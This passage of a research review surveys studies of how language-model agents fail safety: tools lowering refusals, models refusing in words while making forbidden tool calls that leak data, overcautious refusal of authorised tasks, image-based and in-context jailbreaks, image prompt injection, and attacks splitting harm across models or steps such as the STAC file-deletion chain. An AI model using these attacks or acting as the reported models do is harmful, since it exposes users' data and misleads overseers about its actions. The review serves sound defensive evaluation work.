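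Models complied with more than half of the reworded requests in areas such as fraud and discrimination, but still refused most requests for hate speech. Hate speech is harder to disguise because the text is hateful whichever tool produces it, while fraud can be split into steps that each look like office work.

This experiment can't show what access to tools does by itself, because the wording changed too. Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026) separated the two in *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*. They criticised Yu and colleagues for treating access to tools as a single variable, when it combines seeing a tool with acting through it. They tested eight open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, on harmful requests from AgentHarm, a public collection of agent tasks. They kept the requests the same and changed the instructions around them in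 steps.

Telling the models they were agents made little consistent difference. Showing them the relevant tools lowered refusals in all eight models, even when they were told to answer in ordinary prose. Telling them to use the tools lowered refusals further. For example, Qwen3-32B refused 97% of requests in conversation and 97% when told it was an agent, but 81% when shown the tools and about 30% when told to use them. Across the eight models, the total fall ranged from 16 to 84 percentage points, and showing the tools alone accounted for between 23% and 62% of it.

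Rodríguez and colleagues acknowledge that their scoring method changed. A language model judged the conversational answers, but once tools were visible, a program checked for the harmful tool call. If the program counts only actual calls as compliance, this change should make refusals look more common, so it probably doesn't explain the fall in refusals.

Measurements of the models' internal activity suggest why they refused less often with tools. A simple classifier could still use that activity to distinguish harmful from harmless requests, but the models refused only when the signal of harm was considerably stronger than without tools. Rodríguez and colleagues switched off extended reasoning where they could, so the gap in refusals may differ in agents that reason at length before acting.

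### Refusing in words and acting anyway

A model can also refuse a request and still act on it in the same run. *Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) measured how often this happened in GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeepSeek V3.2, GLM-4.7, Grok 4.1 Fast and Kimi K2.5. The tasks came from pharmaceuticals, finance, education, employment, law and computer infrastructure. Most of the requests sought forbidden data, many of them using jailbreaks, which are inputs meant to get past a model's safety training. The mock tools returned records with made-up personal details, so any leak was easy to recognise. Of the 17,420 usable runs, 3,887 involved legitimate requests.

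Cartagena and Teixeira define two measures, and no run can count towards both:

- GAP: the model attempts a forbidden tool call, but its final answer refuses the request and contains none of the planted personal data.
- LEAK: the model attempts a forbidden tool call, and its answer contains some of that data.

The operator's instructions were neutral, encouraged tool use, or reminded the model to check that each action was authorised. Even with the safety reminders, all six models produced GAP cases. There were 219 in total, about 5% of the roughly 4,500 runs with harmful requests under those instructions. Nearly half came from legal tasks.

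GPT-5.2 had the largest difference between what it said and what it did. Under instructions that encouraged tool use, it refused in 266 runs but also attempted a forbidden call in 211 of them (79%). A low GAP score doesn't prove that a model is safe, because a model that never refuses scores zero. Leaks were more common than GAP cases overall. With neutral instructions, LEAK rates were 11% for Claude and between 42% and 57% for the other five models.

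Every run in this experiment had tools, although later papers cite it as a comparison of chat with tool use. The experiment therefore doesn't show what the models would have done without tools. It does show that a refusal in the final answer is poor evidence about the tool calls that came before it.

A milder reading is also possible. Because the calls precede the final answer, a model may fetch some records, see that they are confidential and decline to pass them on. Cartagena and Teixeira fairly reply that the query has already reached the data source by then. They also doubt that the 167 cases with exactly one forbidden call were exploration. I find that less convincing, because we would expect one call followed by a refusal from a model that looked once and then changed its mind. *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) reports the same sequence in open-weight models that received plain harmful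 requests and could choose whether to call a tool, so it can occur without a jailbreak.

The mock tools also limit what the results can show. They return all their data to any caller without a login or permission check, and in four of the six fields any call to a data tool counts as forbidden. In one run, Claude recognised a jailbreak and decided not to follow it, but still requested four secret credentials, reasoning that the tools' access controls would determine whether to release them. A blocking layer stopped those calls, but without it the mock tools would have returned the credentials. The model relied on a safeguard that might not exist, much as Copilot's image rules depended on how an approved address would handle a request.

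Much of Claude's safety record in the experiment also comes from not calling tools. With neutral instructions, it attempted no forbidden call in 80% of runs, compared with 21% to 33% for the other models, but it called no tool in 74% of runs. For each of the six models, only 11% to 24% of the runs with at least one tool call had no forbidden calls.

Safety reminders raised the share of runs without a forbidden attempt from 31% to 73% for GPT-5.2 and from 80% to 95% for Claude. But these runs averaged only one to three requests to the model, so the reminders had little time to lose their effect the way they did in Anthropic's tests of Mythos 5.

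*Behavior Beyond Text* (Gupta, Saha and colleagues, 2026) tested five open-weight models on 384 harmful requests in chat without tools, with tools, and with tools plus added pressure to comply. Of the requests that a model refused in chat, between 10% and 52% led to an unsafe call when the model had tools but no added pressure. Safety reminders cut the rate of unsafe calls from 25% to 3% for Gemma 3 27B, but only from 63% to 39% for Qwen3-14B.

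Starting from the refused requests means that the results can only get worse, because a request that the model accepted in chat and then handled safely with tools never enters the count. The overall rates give a different picture for three of the five models:

| Model | Failed to refuse in chat | Made an unsafe call with tools |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 57% | 35% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 37% | 17% |
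| Command-R 7B | 33% | 11% |

These columns measure different things, since a model with tools could still have given harmful help in words. Command-R called a tool on only 11% of the harmful requests, and every one of those calls was unsafe. The experiment shows that a refusal in chat often doesn't carry over to tool use. It doesn't show that tools make models more dangerous overall, because the net effect on harm depends on the model and on how readily it uses tools.

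### When the test format changes the score

*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) found much smaller effects on average, and traced much of the largest one to how the questions reached the model. A scaffold is software that organises a model's work, for example by running the model in a loop or dividing a task among several copies of it. Gringras tested six models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, on social bias, truthfulness, sycophancy (agreeing with users to please them) and whether they refuse the right requests. The study covers 60,112 scored answers.

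Running the model in a loop with tools lowered the combined safety score by 0.8 percentage points compared with asking it questions directly. A scaffold in which a second copy of the model criticised the first lowered it by the same amount. A map-reduce scaffold, which splits a question into parts, has separate copies answer them and combines the results, lowered it by 7.3 points.

Three of the four tests used multiple-choice questions, and map-reduce usually dropped the answer options when it split up the questions. The copies answered open-ended questions, and the final step had to fit their replies to options the copies had never seen. When Gringras gave every copy the options, on a sample of 200 questions, four of the models recovered between 40% and 91% of the loss, and Llama 4 recovered none. Restoring the options also changed the prompts in other ways, so these figures don't exactly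 isolate the effect of format.

In a separate comparison of matched questions, models looked better on the open-ended versions, scoring about 5 points higher on bias, 6 on truthfulness and 20 on sycophancy. A program scored the multiple-choice answers while a language model judged the open-ended ones, so part of the difference may come from the scoring. Gringras also found that detecting refusals by keyword, instead of using a language model as judge, would have created, reversed or exaggerated four of five exploratory findings.

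None of the experiments on harmful requests described above relies on multiple-choice questions, so missing options can't explain their results. The broader objection that a change in form or scoring can look like a change in safety matters most for the tool-framing experiment, which changed the form of the request. Refusals fell in that experiment, but we can't attribute the fall to the tools. The results of Gupta and colleagues have a similar problem, because only their tool prompts named specific tools.

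Yu and colleagues avoided this by keeping the prompts identical, though they still had to compare advice with actions. Differences in wording are less likely to affect Rodríguez and colleagues' results, since they kept each request the same and added the tools in steps.

In *Mind the GAP*, the refusal and the forbidden call come from the same run, so the format did not change between them. The study's main weakness is that Cartagena and Teixeira detected refusals by matching word patterns. When they had GPT-5.2 judge a sample, it agreed with the patterns in 97.1% of cases, and nearly all the disagreements were refusals that the patterns had missed. The figure of 219 is therefore more likely to be too low than too high, although GPT-5.2 was an awkward choice of judge because it was also a subject of the experiment.

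Gringras's near-zero result for the tool loop does not show that tools are harmless. The loop offered a calculator, a scratchpad and a search of the question's own text, none of which could move money or release a patient's records. The models also used a tool in only about a quarter of runs.

The averages also hide large differences between models. On sycophancy, map-reduce lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8. *Operational Reframing and Approval-Framed Delegation in Multi-Agent LLM Safety* (Liu et al., 2026) reports a similar pattern in a chain of GPT agents, where rewording increased harmful compliance but the planning agent's refusals offset the increase.

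### Newer models

The effect appears smaller in more recent models. *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* (Takehi, Hachiuma and colleagues, 2026) compared models with and without image tools such as zooming. With tools, failures to refuse rose by 4.7 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.7, 4.3 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 2.3 for GPT-5.4. Varying the structure of the prompt separately from access to tools made almost no difference.

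The gap between words and actions is harder to assess in these models because some of them rarely act on harmful requests. *Lumen-bench* (2026) covers 16,822 cases in which a model made a substantive tool call. In 8.57% of them, the model paired a harmful action with a refusal or an ethical objection. The rate was 50% for Llama-4-Scout and about 1% for GPT-4.1. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 made no substantive tool calls, so their rate is undefined. Their inaction on the test's harmful requests is reassuring, but it doesn't show whether they can distinguish a forbidden action from a permitted one.

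Yang, Mi and colleagues (2026), in *AgentBoundary*, tested that distinction directly. They built matched tasks with the same tools and workflow, and varied whether the task looked risky and whether the agent had permission to carry it out. Newer models were very good at avoiding unauthorised actions that looked routine, but they also failed many authorised tasks that looked risky:

| Model | Unauthorised but routine-looking: handled safely | Authorised but risky-looking: completed |
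|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 99.5% | 28.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 99.9% | 40.4% |
| Kimi K3 | 99.5% | 58.7% |

Kimi K3 matched GPT-5.5 on safety while completing twice as many of the authorised tasks, so safety does not require excessive caution. The surrounding software also matters. When GPT-5.5 ran inside OpenClaw, an agent framework that pushes the model to keep using tools until it finishes, it completed 36.6% of the authorised tasks with no loss of safety.

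A language model simulated the tools in these tasks, and a simulated tool may behave more predictably than a real one. Automated judges scored the results, and human reviewers usually gave similar scores. Yang and colleagues ran every task with tools, so their results don't show whether these models still refuse more readily in conversation. Developers have released newer models since these experiments.

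## Harm split between an image and a text

When a model accepts both images and text, users and attackers can also split a request between the two. People often group three different problems under this description. First, a user may write a harmful request into a picture instead of typing it. Second, a sentence and a picture that are each harmless may be harmful together. Third, a picture may contain instructions for an agent with tools, which is a form of prompt injection.

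A program that extracts written words from pictures and passes them to a text filter can catch some typeset requests and instructions. It can't catch an image and a text that are harmful only in combination, because neither contains anything to flag on its own.

### How a model combines a picture and a sentence

Jain, Arık and Thakur (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models*, describe the usual design in three stages. Each modality has an encoder, a network that turns the input into a vector (a long list of numbers). A fusion step combines the vectors into one joint representation, and a decoder generates the answer from that. For an image v and a text t:

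z = fuse(E_image(v), E_text(t)), answer = decode(z)

The answer therefore depends on both inputs at once, whereas a text filter works from t alone and an image filter from v alone.

Suppose someone sends a photo of a job offer and asks, "Should I go for it?" Someone else sends a photo taken from the edge of a high roof and asks which tower is in the distance. Both messages are harmless, but if "Should I go for it?" comes with the roof photo, the sender may be in danger. A text filter that allows the first message must allow that question, and an image filter that allows the second must allow that photo, so the dangerous combination gets past both filters, however accurate each one is. Only a check that considers the text and image together can tell these messages apart, as newer guards such as CrossGuard are designed to do.

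The model processes the image and text together, so it could refuse, but Jain and colleagues give several reasons why it may not. Safety training is commonly strongest for text. Image encoders often come from earlier training on pictures alone and keep the weaknesses from that training. A typed sentence and a picture of the same sentence reach the joint representation by different routes, so a refusal learned for one may not apply to the other. Some models also give the picture much less weight than the text, which is a problem when the picture changes what the sentence means.

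An attacker can also target the joint representation directly by making small changes to an image that move its vector close to that of an unrelated concept. A person looking at the image notices nothing odd.

### Requests written into pictures

In *Which Image Property Carries the Jailbreak?* (October 2026), Chen, Dawoud and colleagues examined four published families of image attack. They sent 313 harmful requests from StrongREJECT, a public test set, to five models. An automated judge scored the answers, and the attack success rate is the share that gave substantial help.

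The families differ in how they present the request. FigStep typesets it in a picture, and MML does the same but disguises the text. CS-DJ splits the request into parts and places them in a grid among other pictures. VisCo surrounds the request with an invented scene.

The control conditions are the most useful part of the design. On GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, the bare text request succeeded 1.3% of the time. The rate was 0.0% with an unrelated harmless image attached and 28.4% with a CS-DJ image. The other models followed the same pattern, with one exception that Chen and colleagues flag for GLM-4.1V-Thinking. So merely attaching an image doesn't weaken refusals. It is less clear from this comparison what does weaken them, because the attack also replaces the typed request with an innocuous sentence.

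Success rates varied widely across attacks and models:

| Attack | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Qwen3-VL-8B | Gemma-3-4B | GLM-4.1V-Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FigStep | 0% | 1% | 13% | 29% | 73% |
| MML, mirrored text | 81% | 2% | 90% | 96% | 78% |
| MML, encoded text | 83% | 0% | 41% | 95% | 39% |
| CS-DJ | 28% | 32% | 29% | 60% | 84% |
| VisCo | 26% | 3% | 24% | 57% | 67% |

GPT-4o refused all the plainly typeset requests but complied with more than 80% of the disguised ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted both kinds but failed on about a third of the CS-DJ grids. A developer who tested either model only on typeset text would have thought it much safer than it was.

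The papers disagree about why these attacks work. CS-DJ proposes that visual complexity distracts the model from the harm, while VisCo relies on a scene that fits the request. Chen and colleagues tried to resolve the disagreement by keeping the harmful instruction identical and changing the picture around it.

The effect of a larger image grid on attack success is still unknown. In an early test on Gemma-3-4B, success rose by 46 percentage points as the grid grew from one tile to twelve, but the smaller grids left out the tiles that contained the request, so the model had nothing harmful to comply with. Chen and colleagues then ran a corrected test that always included the request and varied only the number of different distracting pictures, not the number of tiles. Success stayed at about 46% on Gemma and went from 18.5% to 22.0% on Qwen3-VL-8B, a difference that could easily be chance.

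The relevance of the scenes to the request measurably affected one model. When Chen and colleagues paired each request with scenes generated for a different request, success on Qwen3-VL-8B fell by 11.9 points. It fell by 8.9 points when the swapped scenes came from the same category of harm. Success on the other four models did not change significantly.

A difference in padding and borders affected success rates more than relevance did. On Gemma, success rates were 60% and 41% for two versions of the same kind of grid, one of which had far more white space. A filter designed around the meaning of images would not account for this difference. Simple measures of visual detail couldn't reliably separate the attack tiles from ordinary photographs either.

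### Pictures that make a request look legitimate

A picture can also help an attacker without containing the request. *MMJailBench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) separately varies the harmful aim, the way the text frames it, the content of the accompanying picture, and whether the instruction arrives as typed text or as text in an image. Wang and colleagues tested each of 16 models on all 16,320 combinations of 272 aims, six framings, five kinds of picture and two ways of delivering the instruction.

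The wording used to frame the request affected the success rate more than any other factor, including anything in the pictures. Averaged over the models, requests presented as a fictional story had a success rate more than 40 percentage points higher than those presented as a system role.

Without an image, attacks succeeded in 34.8% of cases. Blank images, visual noise and nature scenes raised that rate by at most 2.2 percentage points, which agrees with the control in Chen and colleagues' experiment. Pictures related to the task raised it by between 8.5 and 13.0 points. Authorisation documents had the largest effect, followed by identity credentials, and Wang and colleagues suggest that models trust apparent authority too much.

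That explanation is plausible, but authority pictures lead only narrowly, and not in every model. The average of the 16 models' separate success rates is 46.7% for authorisation documents and 45.3% for pictures of danger. For Gemini 3 Flash, authorisation documents had the lowest success rate of the five kinds of picture. It is safer to conclude that relevant pictures weaken refusals and that the effect of each kind varies by model.

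Wang and colleagues also examined the internal activity of one open-weight model, Gemma 3 12B. The activity differed depending on whether the request came with an authorisation document or a picture of danger, and the difference grew from layer to layer. The model's attention to the words describing the harm was also lower with the document. These results fit the idea that the image changes how the model processes the text, but they are correlations in a single model.

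Attacks succeeded less often on average when the instruction was written into the image (40.6%) than when it was typed (50.7%). Models misread the picture in 4.1% of image cases, which could explain part of the gap, but leaving those cases out still gives 42.3% against 50.9%. The high rates for MML don't necessarily contradict this, because MML disguises its text, whereas Wang and colleagues used a clear standard layout. The difference between image and typed text ranged from under one percentage point on some models to about 50 on LLaVA-OneVision-1.5.

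None of these rates measures how often an image and a text that are harmless separately become harmful together. In both experiments the request was already harmful, and the pictures only hid it, split it up or made it look more acceptable. Jain and colleagues report studies in which inputs that looked innocuous separately became harmful when combined, including work on medical models by Huang and others (2025) that paired questions with mismatched images. These studies are evidence that the problem exists, but they aren't enough to estimate a general rate. Such a rate would be hard to define, because the same pair can be innocent or alarming depending on who sends it.

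### A harmless image task before the harmful request

Agents increasingly use tools on images, for example to crop a photo or detect the objects in it. In *When Think-with-Image Meets Safety*, Tian, Hu and colleagues (2026) found that such tool use made a model harder to jailbreak with a later harmful request. They had expected that it might make jailbreaks easier.

In the main condition, the model first solved a harmless visual puzzle by sending a request to an image tool and using the picture it returned. The model then received a harmful question with an adversarial image. The judge, another language model, read only the final answer. Every condition used the same 202 questions, sampled from MM-SafetyBench, a public test set.

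On Qwen3-VL-235B, attack success fell from 36.1% when the model answered directly to 23.8% after the tool task. In a sample of this size, that means about 48 successful attacks instead of 73. All seven models in the detailed comparison improved:

| Model | Direct answer | After image-tool task | After ordinary text turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 34.2% | 22.3% | 33.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 42.6% | 28.2% | 38.1% |
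| Qwen3-VL-235B | 36.1% | 23.8% | 38.1% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 45.0% | 21.8% | 44.1% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 42.1% | 23.3% | 43.1% |
| Llama-4-Scout | 41.6% | 34.7% | 44.1% |
| Pixtral-Large | 54.0% | 39.1% | 51.0% |

The last column shows whether an earlier exchange of any kind makes a model more careful. A completed turn of text made little difference. An earlier turn on a harmful topic also made little difference, leaving the rate on Qwen3-VL-235B at 35.6%.

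The benefit seems to require the exchange with the tool, and the content of the returned image hardly matters. When Tian and colleagues kept the exchange but replaced the returned picture, attacks succeeded 24.8% of the time with a harmless picture, 26.2% with an unsafe-looking one and 25.7% with a blank or noisy one. When they placed a generated picture in the conversation without a tool call, attacks still succeeded 35.6% or 38.1% of the time, depending on the picture. They didn't report a condition in which the model called another kind of tool and read a text result, so their experiment can't show whether the effect is specific to images.

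Their proposed cause is a shift in the model's internal state. Let h be the vector of activity at one layer, and let u be a direction along which safe answers tend to score higher than unsafe ones. The product u·h is then a safety score, and the model gives a harmful answer when the score falls below some threshold. If the tool exchange adds a vector v to the activity, the new score is

u·(h + v) = u·h + u·v

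When u·v is positive, every score rises and fewer answers fall below the threshold. Tian and colleagues prove this, but their proof only restates the assumption. Experiments are needed to determine whether tool use moves the model in that direction.

The test used Qwen3-VL-8B, whose internal activity could be read and altered. After tool use, this activity separated safe from unsafe answers more cleanly, with AUC rising from 0.850 to 0.942 (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation). The direction in the activity that separated the two stayed nearly the same whichever picture the tool returned.

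Tian and colleagues next changed the model's internal activity while it was answering. Without any tool use, adding the safety direction found in direct answers reduced attack success from 36.6% to 23.8%. Subtracting it after a tool task raised attack success from 24.8% to 31.7%. These results show that the direction influences behaviour. They are weaker evidence that tool use works through the same mechanism, because adding the direction found after tool use to direct answers reduced attack success only from 36.6% to 34.5%. The researchers didn't inject the average shift v, and they describe their evidence as partial support.

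The size of the effect is also somewhat uncertain. Five identical runs of Qwen3-VL-8B after the tool task gave success rates from 17.3% to 24.8%, because of small numerical differences in the hardware. The main effect is larger than this variation, but the differences between returned pictures are not. And 67 of the 202 questions concern legal, financial or health advice or government decisions, so a "successful attack" may be only some unlicensed financial guidance.

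As the previous section described, Takehi and colleagues found a small effect in the opposite direction. The two results are compatible because Takehi and colleagues gave models image tools for the request under test, while Tian and colleagues had models use tools on a harmless puzzle first. An attacker who controls the conversation can skip the puzzle. An operator could add one, but that would require an extra tool exchange, and nobody has tested the benefit against attackers who know about the puzzle.

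### Examples that push a model towards compliance

Earlier turns can also make a model less safe. *Understanding In-Context Multimodal Jailbreaks via Posterior Reweighting* (Zhang, Mistry and colleagues, 2026) studies prompts that contain examples of harmful questions with compliant answers. Learning from examples in a prompt is normally useful, but these examples teach the model to comply with harmful requests.

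Zhang and colleagues treat the model as if it had a safe mode and a harmful mode, and each example as evidence about which one applies. With k examples, of which a share r are harmful, the probability of the harmful mode is

σ( log(λ / (1 − λ)) + k[rα − (1 − r)β] )

The function σ converts any number into a probability. λ is the probability of the harmful mode before any examples, α is the weight of one harmful example, and β is the weight of one benign example. Safety training lowers λ but doesn't bring it to zero, so enough harmful examples can outweigh it.

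The formula gives a rough estimate of those weights. With eight image examples, two harmful and six benign, attacks on GPT-5.4 succeeded 16.6% of the time, compared with 15.8% with no examples. For Qwen3-VL-8B, the rates were 27.1% and 26.3%. If these small differences mean that the harmful and benign examples roughly cancel out, then 2α is about equal to 6β, and one harmful example weighs about as much as three benign ones.

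Zhang and colleagues compared examples built from altered images, altered text, or both. The final request used the same method as the examples:

| Model and setting | Image | Text | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B, eight examples over several turns | 52.2% | 47.1% | 54.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, no examples | 26.3% | 21.5% | 35.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, eight examples in one prompt | 57.7% | 53.1% | 58.5% |
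| GPT-5.4, no examples | 15.8% | 10.8% | 21.1% |
| GPT-5.4, eight examples in one prompt | 44.5% | 35.7% | 48.4% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, no examples | 19.7% | 19.3% | 24.6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, eight examples in one prompt | 47.1% | 40.1% | 50.2% |

Mixed attacks succeeded most often. Combining image and text helped in the final request, but the examples added no further advantage. Without examples, mixed requests already led image requests by 5 to 9 points, and after eight examples the lead had shrunk to between 1 and 4 points.

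How much better image attacks do than text attacks also depends on the strength of each attack, and there is no common scale for comparing the two strengths. Zhang and colleagues limited how far each pixel could change, and separately limited the change to the vectors that represent words. Doubling the pixel limit raised the success rate on Qwen3-VL-8B from 57.7% to 66.1%, a bigger difference than the one between image and text attacks. Their result doesn't conflict with the finding that plainly rendered instructions do worse than typed ones, because Wang and colleagues moved the same words into a picture, while Zhang and colleagues optimised the pictures to do damage.

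Spreading the examples over several turns barely reduced their effect. A safeguard that checks each message in isolation would miss most of this evidence, just as a per-call check misses where data came from.

### Instructions to agents, and other modalities

When a model has tools, an image can cause it to act as well as answer. Jain and colleagues describe a 2023 laboratory demonstration by Fu and others in which altered images led a model to call tools, including one that managed a calendar, although the user's text had not asked for this. In 2024, Gu and others showed that a single image could jailbreak a large population of agents. Those models are now obsolete, but operators can still easily make the mistake of assuming that the user's typed request explains an agent's actions. That assumption leaves them with no protection when an image causes the action, since the tool call itself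 may be perfectly well formed.

More recent work shows that an attacker doesn't need access to the model's internals. Jain and colleagues cite studies, including Clusmann and others (2025), that embedded instructions in images and tested them through ordinary queries. But only 14 of the 65 studies they tabulate concern control over a model's behaviour, and not all of those involve tools. When the attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot used images, they did so to carry stolen data out, not to bring instructions in.

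Sound and video have received even less attention. Of the 65 studies, nine involve audio and four specifically target video. In one of these studies, Roh and others (2025) found that changing the language and accent made spoken jailbreaks substantially more successful, which suggests that safety training in text carries over poorly to speech. Hu and others (2025) got past defences that work on single images by spreading harmful cues across the frames of a video. A filter that examines one frame at a time can miss such harm, just as a filter that examines only the image can miss harm split between an image and its text.

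### Commercial models and automated judges

Whether a model is open-weight is a poor guide to how it will perform. In Wang and colleagues' results, success rates ranged from 2.2% for GPT-5 to 78.4% for GLM-4.6V, both commercial models. The open-weight Qwen3-VL-8B had a rate of 19.8%, while Qwen3-VL-Plus, a commercial model in the same family, had a rate of 62.0%. An operator therefore can't estimate a commercial model's rate by lowering an open-weight model's rate by a standard amount.

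Harmful examples raised attack success on GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash much as they did on the open-weight models, though from a lower starting point. The effect of relevant scenes that Chen and colleagues found didn't extend beyond one open-weight model. The protective effect of image-tool work is untested on closed commercial models, since Tian and colleagues used only models with downloadable weights.

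A low compliance rate on one test doesn't guarantee a low rate on another, either. GPT-5 complied in about 2% of cases with the fixed framings of Wang and colleagues. Its successor, GPT-5.4, complied in 44.5% when Zhang and colleagues used a much stronger attack with optimised images and eight examples. These experiments don't show how models released since then would respond.

All four experiments used language models as judges, which vary in reliability. Wang and colleagues had GPT-5 score every answer, including its own. Human experts' ratings gave an overall success rate within 0.3 points of GPT-5's, so a large general bias is unlikely. Chen and colleagues had a person label 250 answers, deliberately including many borderline ones, and the judge's labels matched 80% of the person's. Using the human labels instead would have changed the success rates by 2 to 7 points. Two automated judges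 differed by as much as 18 points on one condition, which is more than the effect of relevant scenes on Qwen3-VL-8B. Differences of a few points between attacks therefore mean little unless they also appear with a different judge.

A success rate can also mislead when the model never answered. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a success rate of zero on grids filled with visual noise, but Chen and colleagues found in the logs that the provider's interface had returned an empty reply or an error for all 313 requests. It had done the same for 42% of the grids with relevant scenes but only 4% of those with unrelated photographs. As a result, relevant scenes looked less dangerous than unrelated photographs across all requests (22% against 32%), but more dangerous among the requests that reached the model (about 38% against 33%). Neither comparison is sound, because nobody outside the company knows why the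 interface blocked those requests.

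## Harm split across several steps or models

An attacker can also split a harmful task into parts and send them to different models, to separate conversations with one model, or to one agent as successive steps of a job. A model that would refuse the whole task may still do a part of it, because an honest user might make the same request.

### A capable model and a willing one

*Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) uses experiments to argue that models should be tested together. The most capable models usually refuse harmful requests, while weaker open-weight models often comply but do the work badly. Many harmful tasks have a difficult but harmless part and an easy but harmful part, so an attacker can give the first to the capable model and the second to the weak one. Unlike a jailbreak, this attack never makes the capable model produce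 anything forbidden, so even perfect refusals of harmful requests would not prevent it.

In the formal version by Jones and colleagues, the attacker has a set of models. At each turn, the attacker looks at all earlier outputs, picks a model and writes it a prompt. The attacker succeeds if any output meets a condition for harm. With only one model in the set, this is ordinary misuse. The attacker's abilities must also be limited, because a person who could write the harmful output unaided would gain nothing from the models. Jones and colleagues therefore fixed each strategy in advance and automated it.

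They first divided tasks by hand. One task was to write a program that does its job but contains a deliberate security hole. Claude 3 wrote a secure program, and a weaker model then added the hole. GPT-4 judged whether the result worked and had the intended flaw in 300 cases:

| Weaker model | Best result alone | With Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.0% | 10.0% |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.0% | 4.0% |
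| Llama 2 70B | 3.3% | 42.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 24.3% | 49.7% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 25.3% | 31.3% |

Claude 3 Opus alone scored zero because it refused. Llama 2 70B scored only 3.3% when it did both halves of the divided task, so dividing the task was not enough without the second model. The gain from combining models was much smaller for Mixtral, which could already do the whole task about a quarter of the time.

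Jones and colleagues conclude that the danger will grow as either model improves, but their evidence is thin for the more capable model. Combined with Llama 2 70B, the smallest Claude 3 model gave 39.0% and the largest 42.7%, a difference that chance could easily explain.

DALL-E 3 refuses to draw explicit images, and Stable Diffusion v1.5, an older open model, draws complicated scenes poorly. The researchers combined them by having DALL-E 3 draw innocuous pictures and Stable Diffusion edit them into explicit ones. This worked for 14% of everyday activities (compared with 4% for the best single-model result), 30% of unrealistic scenes (2%) and 54% of yoga poses (12%). The researchers labelled the images themselves without knowing which method had produced each one. They had also adjusted the requests in the last two groups to make the editing easier, so the differences between groups are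 weak evidence of which scenes are riskier.

For tasks with no obvious way to split them up, Jones and colleagues had the weak model invent three harmless tasks that resembled the harmful one. The capable model solved them, and the weak model used the solutions as worked examples. On 130 requests for hacking scripts, this automated method raised Mixtral's success rate from 10.8% to 21.5%. The gain was smaller than in the first experiment, but the method needs no human insight into each task.

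### The same attack on newer models

The models in those experiments are now obsolete. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, tried the attack on newer ones, including GPT-5. They wanted questions that a weak model gets wrong, a cautious model refuses, and a strong model without refusals can answer. Of 4,800 candidates, only 50 biology questions met all the conditions.

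GPT-5 answered 1.3% of these questions correctly when asked directly. When a weak model split each question up and assembled the answers, the rate was 45.3%. Training the weak model to split questions better raised it to 50.6%. The most successful jailbreak reached 18.7%.

The jump from 1.3% overstates the gain, because the questions were multiple choice and a refusal counted as a wrong answer. Random guessing would have beaten GPT-5's direct score. The weak model alone is a fairer baseline, and it scored about as well as guessing. Even after the split, GPT-5 answered only 48% of the smaller questions.

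Splitting helped most against models that often refuse. Gemini 2.5 Pro already answered 64.7% of the questions when asked directly, and splitting raised this to 82.0%, less than the 88.7% reached with the best jailbreaks.

Brown and colleagues then tried to detect the attack. A filter that checked each prompt alone could barely distinguish the parts of a harmful question from the parts of a harmless one, with an AUC of 0.60. Training it on examples of the attack raised this to 0.76. A stronger model, Llama 3 70B, improved from 0.71 to 0.86 when it was given a user's 30 most suspicious prompts together. An attacker can weaken this defence by mixing the parts with many harmless requests.

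The defence also depends on all the requests coming from one identifiable user. Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) proved in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* that if attackers can retry after a block and use accounts the service cannot link, no monitor using only the request history can reliably stop them without often blocking honest users.

An attacker may need only one model. In *MOSAIC-Bench*, Steinberg and Gal (2026) gave nine commercial coding agents from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Moonshot, Zhipu and Minimax sets of three routine programming jobs that together left an exploitable flaw in the software. Depending on the agent, between 53% and 86% of runs ended in a working exploit, and the agents refused only twice in all the staged runs. A program tested each exploit against running software, which is stronger evidence than having a language model review the code.

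In Steinberg and Gal's tests, showing the agent all three jobs at once closed only about half of the gap between the staged jobs and a direct request. Even with all the information they needed, the agents often failed to recognise the combined effect. Reviewing agents that saw the accumulated changes approved 24.8% of them as routine.

### Destroying the only copy of a file

*STAC* (Sequential Tool Attack Chaining; Li, He and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to tool calls within one conversation. In its main example, an attacker asks an agent to compress an important document into an archive, then to delete the original because the archive holds a copy, and then to free up space by clearing out all archives. The last step destroys the only remaining copy. Every tool worked as intended, unlike in the flaws that ChainFuzzer found.

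Li and colleagues built such chains automatically. One model plans between two and six tool calls, and another runs them in the test environment and repairs any that fail. A third writes a conversation that leads naturally to all the calls except the last. A planning model then talks to the agent under test and has up to three attempts to get it to make the final call. The resulting collection has 483 cases with 1,352 sets of interactions between user, agent and environment.

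Across eight agents, the average attack success rate was 80.0% after the first attempt and 91.2% after the third. Seven agents ended above 90%, and Magistral Small ended at 77.8%. Magistral Small rarely refused, so its lower rate was apparently because it was less able to complete the tasks. The agents used GPT-4.1 and open-weight models released no later than mid-2025, so the average does not describe current models.

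Every call except the last is harmless by design, and the last one completes the damage. In the file example, a rule against bulk deletion would stop the attack without any knowledge of the earlier steps. Li and colleagues suggest asking the user to confirm destructive actions, but the attacker in their scenario has taken over or shares the user's account and could give that confirmation, so the request would have to go to someone else.

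The earlier steps still matter because they change the effect of the last call. If the original document were still in place, clearing out the archives would be a nuisance at most. A per-call check would detect the deletion, but not that one of the files is irreplaceable.

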